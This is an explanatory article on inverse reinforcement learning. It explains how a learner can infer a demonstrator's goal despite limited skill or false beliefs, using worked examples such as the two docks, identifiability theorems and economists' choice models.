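# Inferring a demonstrator's goal when their skill is limited or their beliefs about the environment are wrong

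## The problem: goal, skill, movement and belief

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what a person wants from a record of what they do. The person, called the *demonstrator*, might drive a car, guide a robot arm or play a game while a computer program, the *learner*, records each situation and the demonstrator's response. From this record the learner estimates a *reward function*, a numerical score for states or actions that represents the demonstrator's goal. A machine with a good estimate can then work out how to reach the goal, even in situations that nobody has demonstrated.

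Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the demonstrator does the task well, apart from some random error. People often do worse than that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that human departures from rationality are systematic, and list forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs among the causes. Unsteady hands also cause errors. If the learner assumes that every action is a correct step toward the goal, it will infer a goal that includes the mistakes.

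### States, actions and reward

A task is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) defines this as a set of states, which are the situations that can arise; a set of actions; a transition function, or *dynamics*, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action; a reward function; a distribution over starting states; and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For a driver crossing a city, the state might be the junction they have reached, the actions the available turns, the dynamics the roads those turns lead onto, and the reward a penalty for every minute of the journey.

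Reward scores a single moment, whereas a sensible person compares long-run prospects. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, explain the difference: a state can bring little reward itself and still have a high value, because good states usually follow it. The quantity Q(s, a) applies the same idea to choices. It is the total discounted reward a person can expect if they take action a in state s and then carry on according to some policy. Brown and colleagues' formula amounts to

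Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × (expected value of the next state),

where the dynamics determine which next states are likely. So two things go into every Q: what the person wants, and what the action leads to. Someone who is wrong about the second will rank the actions wrongly even though their goal is perfectly clear to them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour.

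### Copying behaviour and inferring a goal

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which fits a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, without inferring a reward function. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe cloning as learning "how" an expert solves a task and IRL as learning "why" they behave as they do. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a driver who wants to cross a city as fast as possible. A clone may learn to turn right at one junction, but it cannot use that at a junction the driver never visited. A learner that has inferred the driver's preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through either. A clone's errors also accumulate, because a small error takes it to a state slightly outside the demonstrations, where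 further errors are more likely.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation is not generally meant to outperform the expert, and that suboptimal experts can pass their errors on to the imitator. Gammelli and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to rank the demonstrations by total reward and train only on the best. This works only if a reward function is already available, which is not the case when the demonstrator's goal has to be inferred.

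Armstrong and Mindermann recommend learning a reward when the machine must outperform humans, transfer to a new environment or be interpretable. Gammelli and colleagues add the case where the machine's body or capabilities differ from the expert's, because even a flawless human policy may then work poorly for the machine.

A demonstration can leave the goal ambiguous. Brown and colleagues give the example of a person who places a vase in the centre of a table, once. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. Infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy (one that scores everything zero explains all of them), so the learner needs a way to weigh the candidates.

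### Noisy rationality and Bayes' rule

The weighing starts from a model of how a person with a given goal would act. The standard choice is *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Better actions are exponentially more likely. To turn the proportion into a probability, divide each exponential by the sum over all the available actions. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they settle on the best action almost every time. With only two actions, the better one has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two Q values:

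| β | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| ln 9 (about 2.2) | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Unless β is 0, the person errs less when more is at stake, unlike in a model with a fixed error rate. β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Brown and colleagues write c for β and describe it as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose the best action. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, omit the parameter and use the scale of the rewards instead.

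Bayes' rule then turns the model of behaviour into a judgement about goals:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R).

Here D is the set of demonstrations. The prior P(R) is how plausible the reward function R is before we see the data. The likelihood P(D | R) is the product of the noisy-rationality probabilities of all the recorded actions, assuming R is the person's goal.

Some invented numbers for the vase illustrate the rule. Suppose the table has ten spots, an acceptable spot earns 1 and any other earns 0, and β = ln 9, so that exp(β) = 9. A person who wants the vase in the centre puts it there with probability 9 / (9 + 9) = 1/2, because the right spot has weight 9 and the nine wrong spots have weight 1 each. If any spot will do, the probability of the centre is 1/10. From equal priors, one placement in the centre moves the odds to 5 to 1 for "centre" over "anywhere", and a second moves them to 25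 to 1. If the spot above the cup is the centre of the table, the cup hypothesis gains exactly as much as "centre", and more placements can't separate the two until someone moves the cup.

Real problems have too many reward functions to list, so Brown and colleagues sample them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits reward functions roughly in proportion to their probability given the demonstrations.

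This inference depends on the likelihood describing the person accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann say that noisy rationality fits human behaviour better on various data sets, but they warn that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference. Noisy rationality treats mistakes as independent, so a person who picks the better of two actions 90% of the time makes the wrong choice three times running with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. A different goal, under which that choice was the right one, gives the same three actions probability 0.9³, or 0.729. A learner that starts from equal priors therefore ends up with odds of 729 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal, and more data of the same kind raises those odds.

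### From goal to outcome

A learner that is to avoid this needs some account of where mistakes come from. One action passes through several stages between the wish and its consequence:

reward function + internal dynamics → plan → intended action → executed action → outcome

The person starts with a goal and with beliefs about how their actions change the world. Reddy and colleagues call these beliefs the *internal dynamics*, and call the way actions actually change the world the *real dynamics*. The goal and beliefs produce a plan, which calls for an *intended action*, what the person means to do now. Their body, or the controls in their hands, turns it into an *executed action*, and the real dynamics turn that into an outcome. The learner typically has a record of the states and executed actions, but not of the goal, beliefs, plan or intended actions.

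Limited skill affects how a demonstrator turns a goal and beliefs into a plan. A cook knows that the rice takes twenty minutes and the fish five, starts them together, and serves cold fish. The cook had the right goal and the right facts but did not think the order through.

Motor error enters between the intended and the executed action. Someone typing on a phone aims for one letter and hits its neighbour.

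False belief enters at the start, in the internal dynamics. A driver who expects the tyres to grip takes a bend at the usual speed and skids on ice. The speed was sensible given what the driver believed. Reddy and colleagues' central point is that an action that looks poor in the real world may be close to the best one in the world as the person imagines it. They cite a classic experiment in which people's judgements about projectiles were closer to Aristotelian impetus theory than to Newtonian mechanics, because people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

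Reddy and colleagues had 12 participants play Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft with three engines. The players steered as though gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. Afterwards they rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "My actions were carried out" averaged 4.83, and "My intended actions were carried out" averaged 2.75. Twelve people is a small group, but we would expect a gap in this direction if the controls did roughly what the players pressed but not what they were trying to achieve. Reddy and colleagues use "intended action" to mean what the person would have done with perfect knowledge of the real dynamics. In the chain above, it means the press or movement the person had in mind, even if it was mistaken.

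The same result can come from any of these sources. A tennis ball in the net may mean the player chose a foolish shot, mishit a good one, or misjudged how the ball would fly. The differences show up, if at all, over many attempts. Slips tend to scatter around what the person intended, so they average out, whereas a false belief shifts every attempt in the same direction.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a single object, the *planner*, to represent everything that turns a reward function into behaviour, including the person's competence, biases, false beliefs and slips. If p is the planner and R the reward function, the person's policy is p(R). The learner observes only the policy, and both p and R are unknown. Even if the learner only needs R, it cannot infer R without assuming something about p.

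Recordings of people who think aloud while they act give some idea of how common each kind of error is. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked paid participants to do this for *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* as they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions in which players must discover both the rules and the goal. The data set contains 144 completed games by 64 people, with 136,876 actions. The researchers counted 1,002 attempts in it that failed to reach a goal or subgoal, 136 inputs that differed from the operation the player intended, and 15 cases in which a player had accepted a wrong conclusion about the rules.

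False beliefs may matter more than the count of 15 against 1,002 suggests. The count leaves out beliefs that players did not say aloud. It also leaves out tentative guesses, because a belief counted as an error only once the player had accepted it. Some of the failed plans also look like gaps in knowledge. One player planned to position an orange object and then a yellow one, but found that moving the yellow one also moved the orange one. The researchers classified this as a planning error. The data set contains only completed games, so it excludes anyone whose misconception kept them from finishing. The games also gave visible feedback, which helps explain why players corrected 134 of the 136 faulty inputs.

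The same recordings suggest that not every action serves the goal. Liu and colleagues classified 47.2% of the human actions as pursuing a goal, 9.1% as only gathering information and 28.4% as doing both. They also identified 57 occasions when players had not yet worked out the level's goal. The action log alone does not show any of this. Liu and colleagues observe that a player who keeps pushing the same object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a false belief.

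### The two docks

A small example contains most of these parts and can be worked through by hand. A person steers a boat to one of two docks, A on the left and B on the right, using two buttons. In reality, the left button takes the boat to A and the right button takes it to B. Each trip needs one press. The person sees where the boat went only after the last trip, so they get no feedback along the way that could correct a wrong belief about the controls. The learner knows what the buttons do and has a log of the presses, and it has to infer which dock the person is trying to reach.

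The dock the person wants is worth 1 to them and the other is worth 0. A trip ends when the boat arrives, so the Q value the person attaches to a button is the worth of the dock they believe it leads to, and the two Q values differ by 1. Their rationality parameter is β = ln 9, about 2.2, so they press the button they think is better with probability 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. The other 10% covers both bad choices and accidental presses, which look the same in the log.

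The person may also wrongly believe that the buttons are swapped. They are as reliable as someone who has the buttons right, with the same β and 90% of their presses still going to the button they think is better, but that button now takes the boat to the dock they do not want. A log of mostly right-button presses is therefore equally consistent with a person who wants B and knows the controls and a person who wants A and has them backwards. The learner can distinguish the two by using trips whose destination it already knows.

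## Checking what behaviour can and cannot reveal

Suppose the log from the two docks is very long, and the person pressed left on 90% of the trips. The left button takes the boat to A. Three quite different people would produce this log:

| Goal | Belief about the buttons | β | Q(left), Q(right) | Probability of pressing left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | 1, 0 | 9 / (9 + 1) = 90% |
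| B | swapped | ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | 1, 0 | 9 / (9 + 1) = 90% |
| B | correct | −ln 9 ≈ −2.2 | 0, 1 | 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 90% |

The person in the bottom row knows the controls but has a negative rationality parameter β, so they usually press the button they consider worse. The formula for noisy rationality allows this, odd as it seems, and a learner that fits β freely can infer a negative value.

The three likelihoods are equal for every possible log. Eighteen left presses and two right ones, in a given order, have probability 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², about 0.0015, whichever of these people made them. Bayes' rule therefore keeps the odds between the three at their prior values, whether the log covers 20 trips or 20,000. The log is still strong evidence against some other people. Someone who presses at random (β = 0) would produce those twenty presses with probability 0.5²⁰, about 1,600 times smaller.

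Let g be 1 if the person wants A and −1 if they want B, and let b be 1 if they have the buttons right and −1 if they have them swapped. Then

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g × b × β)).

From a long log, the learner can estimate the product g × b × β, here 2.2, but cannot separate its factors. The product is *identifiable*, meaning that enough data determine it under the stated assumptions, but the goal alone is not. The formula also fits a fourth person, who wants A, has the buttons swapped and has β = −2.2.

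The learner's conclusion about the goal then depends on its prior assumptions. Suppose that both goals are equally likely at the start, that one person in 20 has the buttons swapped, and that one in 1,000 has a negative β. Twenty trips like those above raise the probability of goal A from 50% to about 95%. More trips don't raise it further, because the remaining 5% is almost entirely the probability that the person has goal B and swapped buttons, which the learner can't rule out from the log.

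### Rewards that differ only in their units

Some ambiguity about a demonstrator's goal is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an optimal demonstrator behaves identically in every environment if we multiply all their rewards by a positive number or add the same constant to each state. With discount factor γ, a constant c adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c / (1 − γ), to the total of every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore represent the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. By convention, they rescale every reward function so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1.

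No experiment can exclude the reward function that gives every state the same score, so Amin and Singh require a learner to succeed only when the demonstrator prefers some states to others.

Their proof concerns demonstrators who always choose the best action. If the demonstrator is noisily rational, the learner can infer only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. This is harmless if the learner only has to work out what one person prefers, but it matters if the learner serves two people and has to weigh one person's reward against the other's. The learner can't tell whether someone chooses consistently because they care a lot or because they choose carefully.

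### Ambiguity that more environments remove

Behaviour in a single environment often cannot reveal what the demonstrator wants. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a grid of squares separated by walls, where the demonstrator takes a shortest path to a square x from every starting square. The demonstrator may value only x, or may also place a smaller value on another square, y, and pass through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. Both goals produce the same policy in this grid. When the experimenter moves the walls, the demonstrator prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. The learner then knows that y has value and roughly how much.

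This is *experimental* unidentifiability. Each new environment removes candidates from the feasible reward set, the set of all reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour and the stated assumptions. If the experimenter can choose the dynamics freely, Amin and Singh show how to shrink that set to almost a single goal:

1. Put pairs of states side by side, with one action that stays and one that moves to the other state. The demonstrator's choice shows which state they like better. One environment can compare many pairs at once and so halve the list of candidates for the best state. Repeat until one is left, and do the same for the worst.
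2. In each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Someone who prefers to stay when α is 1/2 values the state at more than halfway up the scale.
3. Adjust α by halving the interval each time, for all states in parallel, until the demonstrator is close to indifferent. The state's reward is then 1 − α.

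The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the tolerated error. For 16 states and a tolerance of 0.01, it is about fifteen. Amin and Singh think it unrealistic for an experimenter to have such complete control over an environment, and they also simulated one who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. The best method that used a single maze still misestimated some state's reward by more than 5, when the largest reward was 10.

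The procedure assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and knows the dynamics the experimenter has set up. A demonstrator who believed each of the two actions had the other's effect would choose the wrong action in every comparison, and the learner would end up with a precise estimate of the opposite of their goal.

### Ambiguity that comes from unknown competence

Armstrong and Mindermann add another kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the learner does not know how competent the demonstrator is. They argue that observing more environments need not resolve it. In the docks example, if the experimenter moves A to the right and B to the left in full view of the person, someone who wants A and knows the controls now presses right. So does someone who wants B and has the controls backwards, and so does someone who wants B, knows the controls and has β = −2.2. All three change their behaviour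 in the same way, so observing the new layout does not distinguish them.

Other changes help somewhat. If the experimenter replaces dock B with open water, worth 0 to everyone, the person who wants A still presses left 90% of the time, while both people who want B press at random because they have nothing to aim for. But other explanations now fit the left presses. The person might value A at −1 and everything else at 0. If they believe the buttons are swapped, they press left to avoid A. If they know which button is which and β = −2.2, they press left because the two minus signs cancel, which makes exp(−2.2 × −1) equal to 9 again.

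A third button, leading to more open water, separates these two. Someone who wants A, or who dislikes A and has a negative β, now presses left 82% of the time. Someone who dislikes A and has left and right swapped thinks two of the buttons are equally good, and presses left only 47% of the time. So the right new environment can expose a false belief, but none can expose the double reversal of goal and β, because (−β) × (−Q) equals β × Q wherever the person is.

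### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the environment and the person's complete policy π. It can therefore already predict everything the person will do, and further observation would add nothing. The learner only has to *decompose* the policy, which means finding a planner p and a reward function R with p(R) = π. Any such pair is *compatible* with the behaviour.

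Theorem 1 of "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" has two parts. First, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Second, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function leads the planner to produce that policy. This follows from the definition of what a planner can produce. So behaviour alone rules out no reward function. For example, a person who always presses left may want A, B or something else, if their planner presses left whatever they want.

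The loss from this ignorance can be measured by a policy's *regret*, which is the highest total reward anyone could collect minus the total that the policy collects. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals. It shows that whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. To see why, take any reward function R, let best and worst be the highest and lowest totals possible under R, and let V be the machine's total. Its regret is best − V if the person wants R, and V − worst if the person wants the exact opposite, −R. The two regrets add up to best − worst, so at least one of them is half of that or more. In the docks example, a machine that must press a button for someone whose goal it doesn't know can do no better than toss a coin. It then loses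 1/2 on average whichever dock the person wants, and the most it could lose is 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as "near-maximal" in their introduction, but this bound guarantees only half the maximum. The bound also describes the worst case over all reward functions, including many that no person has.

Many of the compatible pairs are useless for finding out what someone wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann single out three that anyone can build from the policy alone. They call them degenerate. The table applies them to a person who always presses left:

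| Planner | Reward function | The person, on this reading | A machine that maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs π for any reward function | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and presses left anyway | Has no reason to prefer any action |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the person takes, 0 for others | Wants to press left for its own sake | Copies the person, mistakes included |
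| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the person takes, 0 for others | Dislikes pressing left and always does what they dislike | Does anything except what the person did |

A fourth pair is more worrying because it may not look odd when examined on its own. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. If (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, then so is (−p, −R), because the two reversals cancel. The reversed pair keeps every subtlety of the person's planning, but if R is their true reward function, a machine that acts on −R works directly against them.

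Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show that one action can serve two goals that are exact opposites in that hand. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand would beat her, although Bob has been betting as if he had it. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the probabilities that she is ahead. Or she may want Bob to win big, because she hopes to seduce him, and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. We could tell which goal she has from her reasoning, if we could inspect it, or in practice from how she plays a hand where she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even then we rely on many assumptions about how people work.

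### Why preferring simple explanations does not settle it

Theorems of the form "no method works without assumptions" are common in machine learning, and the usual escape is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object, and argue in three steps:

1. A program that produces any compatible pair can also produce the policy, by applying p to R, for a few extra symbols. So no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy.
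2. A program that produces the policy can produce each of the degenerate pairs for a few more symbols. So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. The sign-flipped pair is two minus signs away from the pair it mirrors, so the two have nearly the same complexity.

Armstrong and Mindermann expect the pair that most of us would call reasonable to take much longer to describe than these pairs, because it has to contain a great deal of detail about human error. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to get the size of such effects right for every bias. Where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, it also has to include a judgement about who is right. American and Indian observers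 explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of choices under risk changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent planner among the simplest. So does limiting only the complexity of the reward function, since the indifferent planner is paired with a reward of zero. Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these can be combined by treating the person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

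### How far the argument reaches

Theorem 1 is true, but it depends on counting every function from rewards to behaviour as a planner. That includes a person who would press the left button whatever they wanted, even if the right button led to a fortune. No serious theory of human behaviour allows for such a person. The theorem proves that a learner must assume something about the planner, but it doesn't show how little the learner can assume and still infer the reward.

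The claims about simplicity are less firmly established than the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann label the overall result informal and two of its parts semi-formal, and the claim that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. All of these claims depend on the programming language. In a language that encoded the reasonable pair as the single symbol "0", that pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations have short programs, but how short those programs must be is a matter of intuition.

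The comparison also has a gap. The reasonable pair must be shown to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour, not just complex, since human behaviour is complex too. If people do work roughly by planning towards goals, that shortest program may already contain their planner and their reward function. The degenerate pairs, which contain the whole policy, would then be slightly longer than the reasonable pair. Against this, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable pair determines how far each action falls short of the best one in every situation, and that the policy alone doesn't supply this information. It is an open question whether a short calculation could derive it from the policy. They offer past failures to find such a calculation as evidence, though not proof, that this is hard.

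That objection does not rule out the sign-flipped pair, which is within a few symbols of the reasonable pair's length even if the reasonable pair is the simplest of all. A small difference in length can still matter, because a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit of program length would put odds of about 1,000 to 1 against a pair that is ten bits longer. But the number of bits, and even which pair is longer, depends on the language used to describe them, so program length is a poor basis for deciding whether someone loves or hates what they are doing.

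None of this is a reason to avoid building explicit assumptions into a learner. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must share assumptions that do not come from behaviour alone. The two researchers call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will make it possible to infer a person's goals.

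### When the learner assumes the form of the planner

Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's result, later theorems take the planner as given and describe the ambiguity that remains. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise this ambiguity for each of the field's most common models of behaviour, including noisy rationality. They also give necessary and sufficient conditions on how far a real demonstrator may depart from each model before inferences about the reward become faulty. The guarantee holds only if the person's behaviour is close enough to the chosen model, and no theorem about the model can check that.

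A learner that knows how the demonstrator plans may still be unable to determine their reward function, because the data only narrow it down. This is called *partial identifiability*, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) analyses it for people who do not discount the future at a constant rate. Hyperbolic discounters, for example, give extra weight to immediate rewards, and so may abandon a plan when a temptation comes near. The behaviour of such people generally reveals too little about their reward function to determine the policy that would serve them best, even when the learner models their discounting correctly. The paper also treats the dynamics as part of the model of behaviour, so a learner that is wrong about the demonstrator's beliefs has the wrong model of behaviour, just as one that is wrong about β does.

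### How economists separate preferences from beliefs

Economists faced the same problem when inferring preferences from decisions about work, saving and investment. Their standard tool, the *dynamic discrete choice model*, is a Markov decision process in which each option's payoff includes a random shock that only the person sees. With the usual distribution for the shocks, the choice probabilities are those of noisy rationality with β = 1. Economists also usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the person's internal dynamics match the real ones.

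Even then, choices do not determine preferences. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains the classic result, due to Rust and to Magnac and Thesmar, that choice probabilities reveal only how much better one option is than another in the long run. That difference is the sum of an immediate part and a discounted future part, and without further restrictions any discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the data equally well. Researchers therefore commonly assume they know the discount factor, the distribution of the payoff shocks and the payoff of one option, which they usually set to zero.

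An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, drop the assumption of rational expectations and prove that choices can still determine both preferences and beliefs. In an invented example that follows one version of their method, women with two working years left have either a low or a high income. Each year they work or stay at home, and we assume that staying at home is worth 0 to them at either income.

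1. In the last year nothing follows, so choices depend on preferences alone. Suppose 20% of the women on low incomes work and 80% of those on high incomes do. For a woman on a low income, working is then worth ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, compared with staying at home.
2. In this model the value of entering the last year at a given income is −ln of the probability of staying at home. A high income is therefore worth ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, more than a low one.
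3. In the year before, 30% of the women on low incomes work. The value of working is now ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, which is 0.54 higher than in the last year. The extra 0.54 has to come from what they expect work to do for next year's income.
4. That expectation is worth the discount factor × the gain in the chance of a high income × 1.39. With a discount factor of 0.9, the women must believe that working raises the chance by 43 percentage points. If income records show that it raises it by 20 points, they are too optimistic.

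The women's choices reveal only the difference they expect work to make. To recover the complete beliefs, An and colleagues assume that the researcher already knows what people believe about one action, or at least about one action in one state. They support this with a survey in which people's survival expectations matched actuarial figures once they reached 68. They also assume that beliefs don't change over time, which rules out people who learn as they go.

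The estimate of what the women expect depends on the assumption about staying at home. If staying at home is in fact worth 1 more on a high income than on a low one, the same choices imply that the women expect a gain of 25 points, not 43. The survey describes a related problem that Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found in models of firms that enter and leave a market. Setting one payoff to zero did not bias predictions about a known addition to profits, but it did bias predictions about a change in how the state of the market evolves, and could even reverse their sign. This matters for helping a mistaken demonstrator, because correcting their beliefs changes the dynamics they plan with.

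When An and colleagues applied their full method to American household data, they found that women on low incomes overestimated the chance that their income would rise, and women on high incomes overestimated the chance that theirs would fall. In their simulation, accurate beliefs would lead women on low and medium incomes to work more and those on high incomes to work less. Their method relies on how choices change as the final year approaches. A task with no final year has no such change, so the method instead needs a variable that people predict correctly and that enters the payoff linearly.

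Related results rely on other restrictions. According to the survey, Aguirregabiria and Magesan studied competition between McDonald's and Burger King in Britain. They recovered beliefs and payoffs together by assuming that some conditions affect one firm's profits but not directly its rival's, and that the researcher already knows a firm's beliefs in two cases. They found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and assuming unbiased beliefs made competition look weaker than it was. Chen (2025), in *Identifying Beliefs in Continuous-Action Dynamic Models*, separates firms' beliefs about future prices of American sulphur dioxide allowances from their payoffs. The method works only if firms can vary their actions continuously and substitute one for another.

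To find out how much people care about the future, economists look for something that affects later payoffs but not present ones. For example, students who respond to a textbook's resale price when they buy a new copy are looking ahead. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses such restrictions, with at least three periods of data, to separate the extra weight people put on the present from ordinary discounting. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead uses assumptions about the shape of payoffs, for instance that each additional unit adds value, but less than the one before. Its estimated bounds depend on small differences in choice probabilities and on how the researchers sort people into types.

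Random error in people's choices can help reveal their beliefs. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people judged which of two cages a sample came from. If they chose without any noise, their choices would show only the point at which they switch answers, and a continuum of different beliefs would fit that point. With noise, a person who is nearly certain errs less often than one who is wavering, so the error rate shows how strong the belief is, and all four parameters of the model become identifiable. In practice, the data may still fail to distinguish someone with accurate beliefs who chooses very noisily from someone with distorted beliefs.

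*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who choose how much effort to spend gathering information. In its benchmark case, which has no unobserved differences between people, part of the utility function is identifiable from their choices even if their beliefs are wrong and the researcher does not know them. Only certain features of another part are identifiable unless the researcher knows the beliefs. If the whole utility function is known, the choices also reveal the beliefs.

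These results show that researchers can distinguish goals from beliefs under assumptions far weaker than perfect knowledge, but they help less when skill is limited. An and colleagues let beliefs be wrong but still assume that people choose the best option given those beliefs, apart from shocks with a known distribution. They don't allow for someone who plans badly from correct beliefs, or for a negative β. The methods also need many repeated choices from people the researcher can treat as alike, which a robot watching one person stack dishes may not have.

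### Assumptions that break the tie

For the two docks, any one of these is enough to favour a goal:

- The person has the buttons right, and β is above 0.
- The learner knows the goal on some trips, and the person's beliefs and β stay the same on the others.
- Swapped beliefs and negative β are both rare, which makes A probable but never certain.

For longer tasks, the following assumptions help, usually several at a time:

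- Choice errors follow a distribution that the learner knows.
- The learner knows the payoff of one option in every state.
- The learner knows what the person believes about one action, and beliefs do not change.
- The learner sees a final decision with no consequences beyond it.
- Some feature of the situation affects future payoffs but not present ones.
- The learner knows the discount factor, or knows enough about the shape of payoffs to bound it.

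## Estimating how skilled each demonstrator is

Many data sets come from several people with different levels of skill. If they all want the same thing, a learner can compare how reliably they choose. Suppose Ana and Ben face the same two actions many times, and Ana picks the better one 73% of the time while Ben picks it 95% of the time. Under noisy rationality, a person's log-odds (the logarithm of one action's probability divided by the other's) equal β times the gap in value between the actions. Ana's log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27), about 1, and Ben's are ln(0.95/0.05), about 3. The gap is the same for both, so Ben's β is about three times Ana's.

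The data settle that ratio and nothing else about the two numbers. All of these fit equally well:

| Gap between the two actions | Ana's β | Ben's β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 |

The bottom row reverses both the goal and β, as in the docks example, and only an assumption rules it out. A theorem in *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) makes this assumption explicit. If we know which of two items has the higher utility, a single comparison determines each person's β up to a scale that everyone shares. If we also know the size of the difference in utility, we can determine the scale.

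A second pair of actions lets the learner check the model. Suppose Ana's log-odds there are 0.5, so she picks the better action 62% of the time. Ben's should be three times that, 1.5, so he should pick it 82% of the time. If he picks it only 60% of the time, either they have different goals or Ben's advantage does not extend to this kind of choice. With n pairs, the learner fits 2n log-odds with n gaps and one ratio, which leaves n − 1 checks.

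The ratio also takes a lot of data to measure, because skilled people make few mistakes. Ben makes about five errors in 100 choices. His log-odds would come out at 3.5 if he happened to make three, and at 2.4 if he made eight.

The most skilled person is not always the most useful one to ask. At β = 5, a person almost always picks the better of two actions whether the rewards differ by 1 or 2, so their choices show which action is better but reveal little about how much better. At β = 1, they pick the better action noticeably more often when the difference is 2. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) reports simulations with 21 teachers whose β values ranged from 0 to 4. Choosing a teacher for each question gave better reward estimates than always asking the most rational one. The selection rule began with high-β teachers to find the sign of a reward difference, then moved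 to low-β teachers to find its size.

When the learner knows the reward function for some task, fitting β is easy. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does this for simulated, biased demonstrators by searching for the positive value of β that brings the noisy-rational policy closest to the demonstrator's policy. The search always returns a value, even if the demonstrator's errors are not random.

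### Fitting expertise together with a policy or a reward

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, fit one good policy and everyone's expertise at the same time. Their learner knows who made each demonstration but not how good anyone is. A person with expertise ρ, between 0 and 1, mixes the optimal policy π* with random choice:

P(a | s) = ρ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions).

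A demonstrator's expertise can differ from state to state. The learner describes each state by the skills it requires and each person by how good they are at each skill, then computes ρ from how well the two match.

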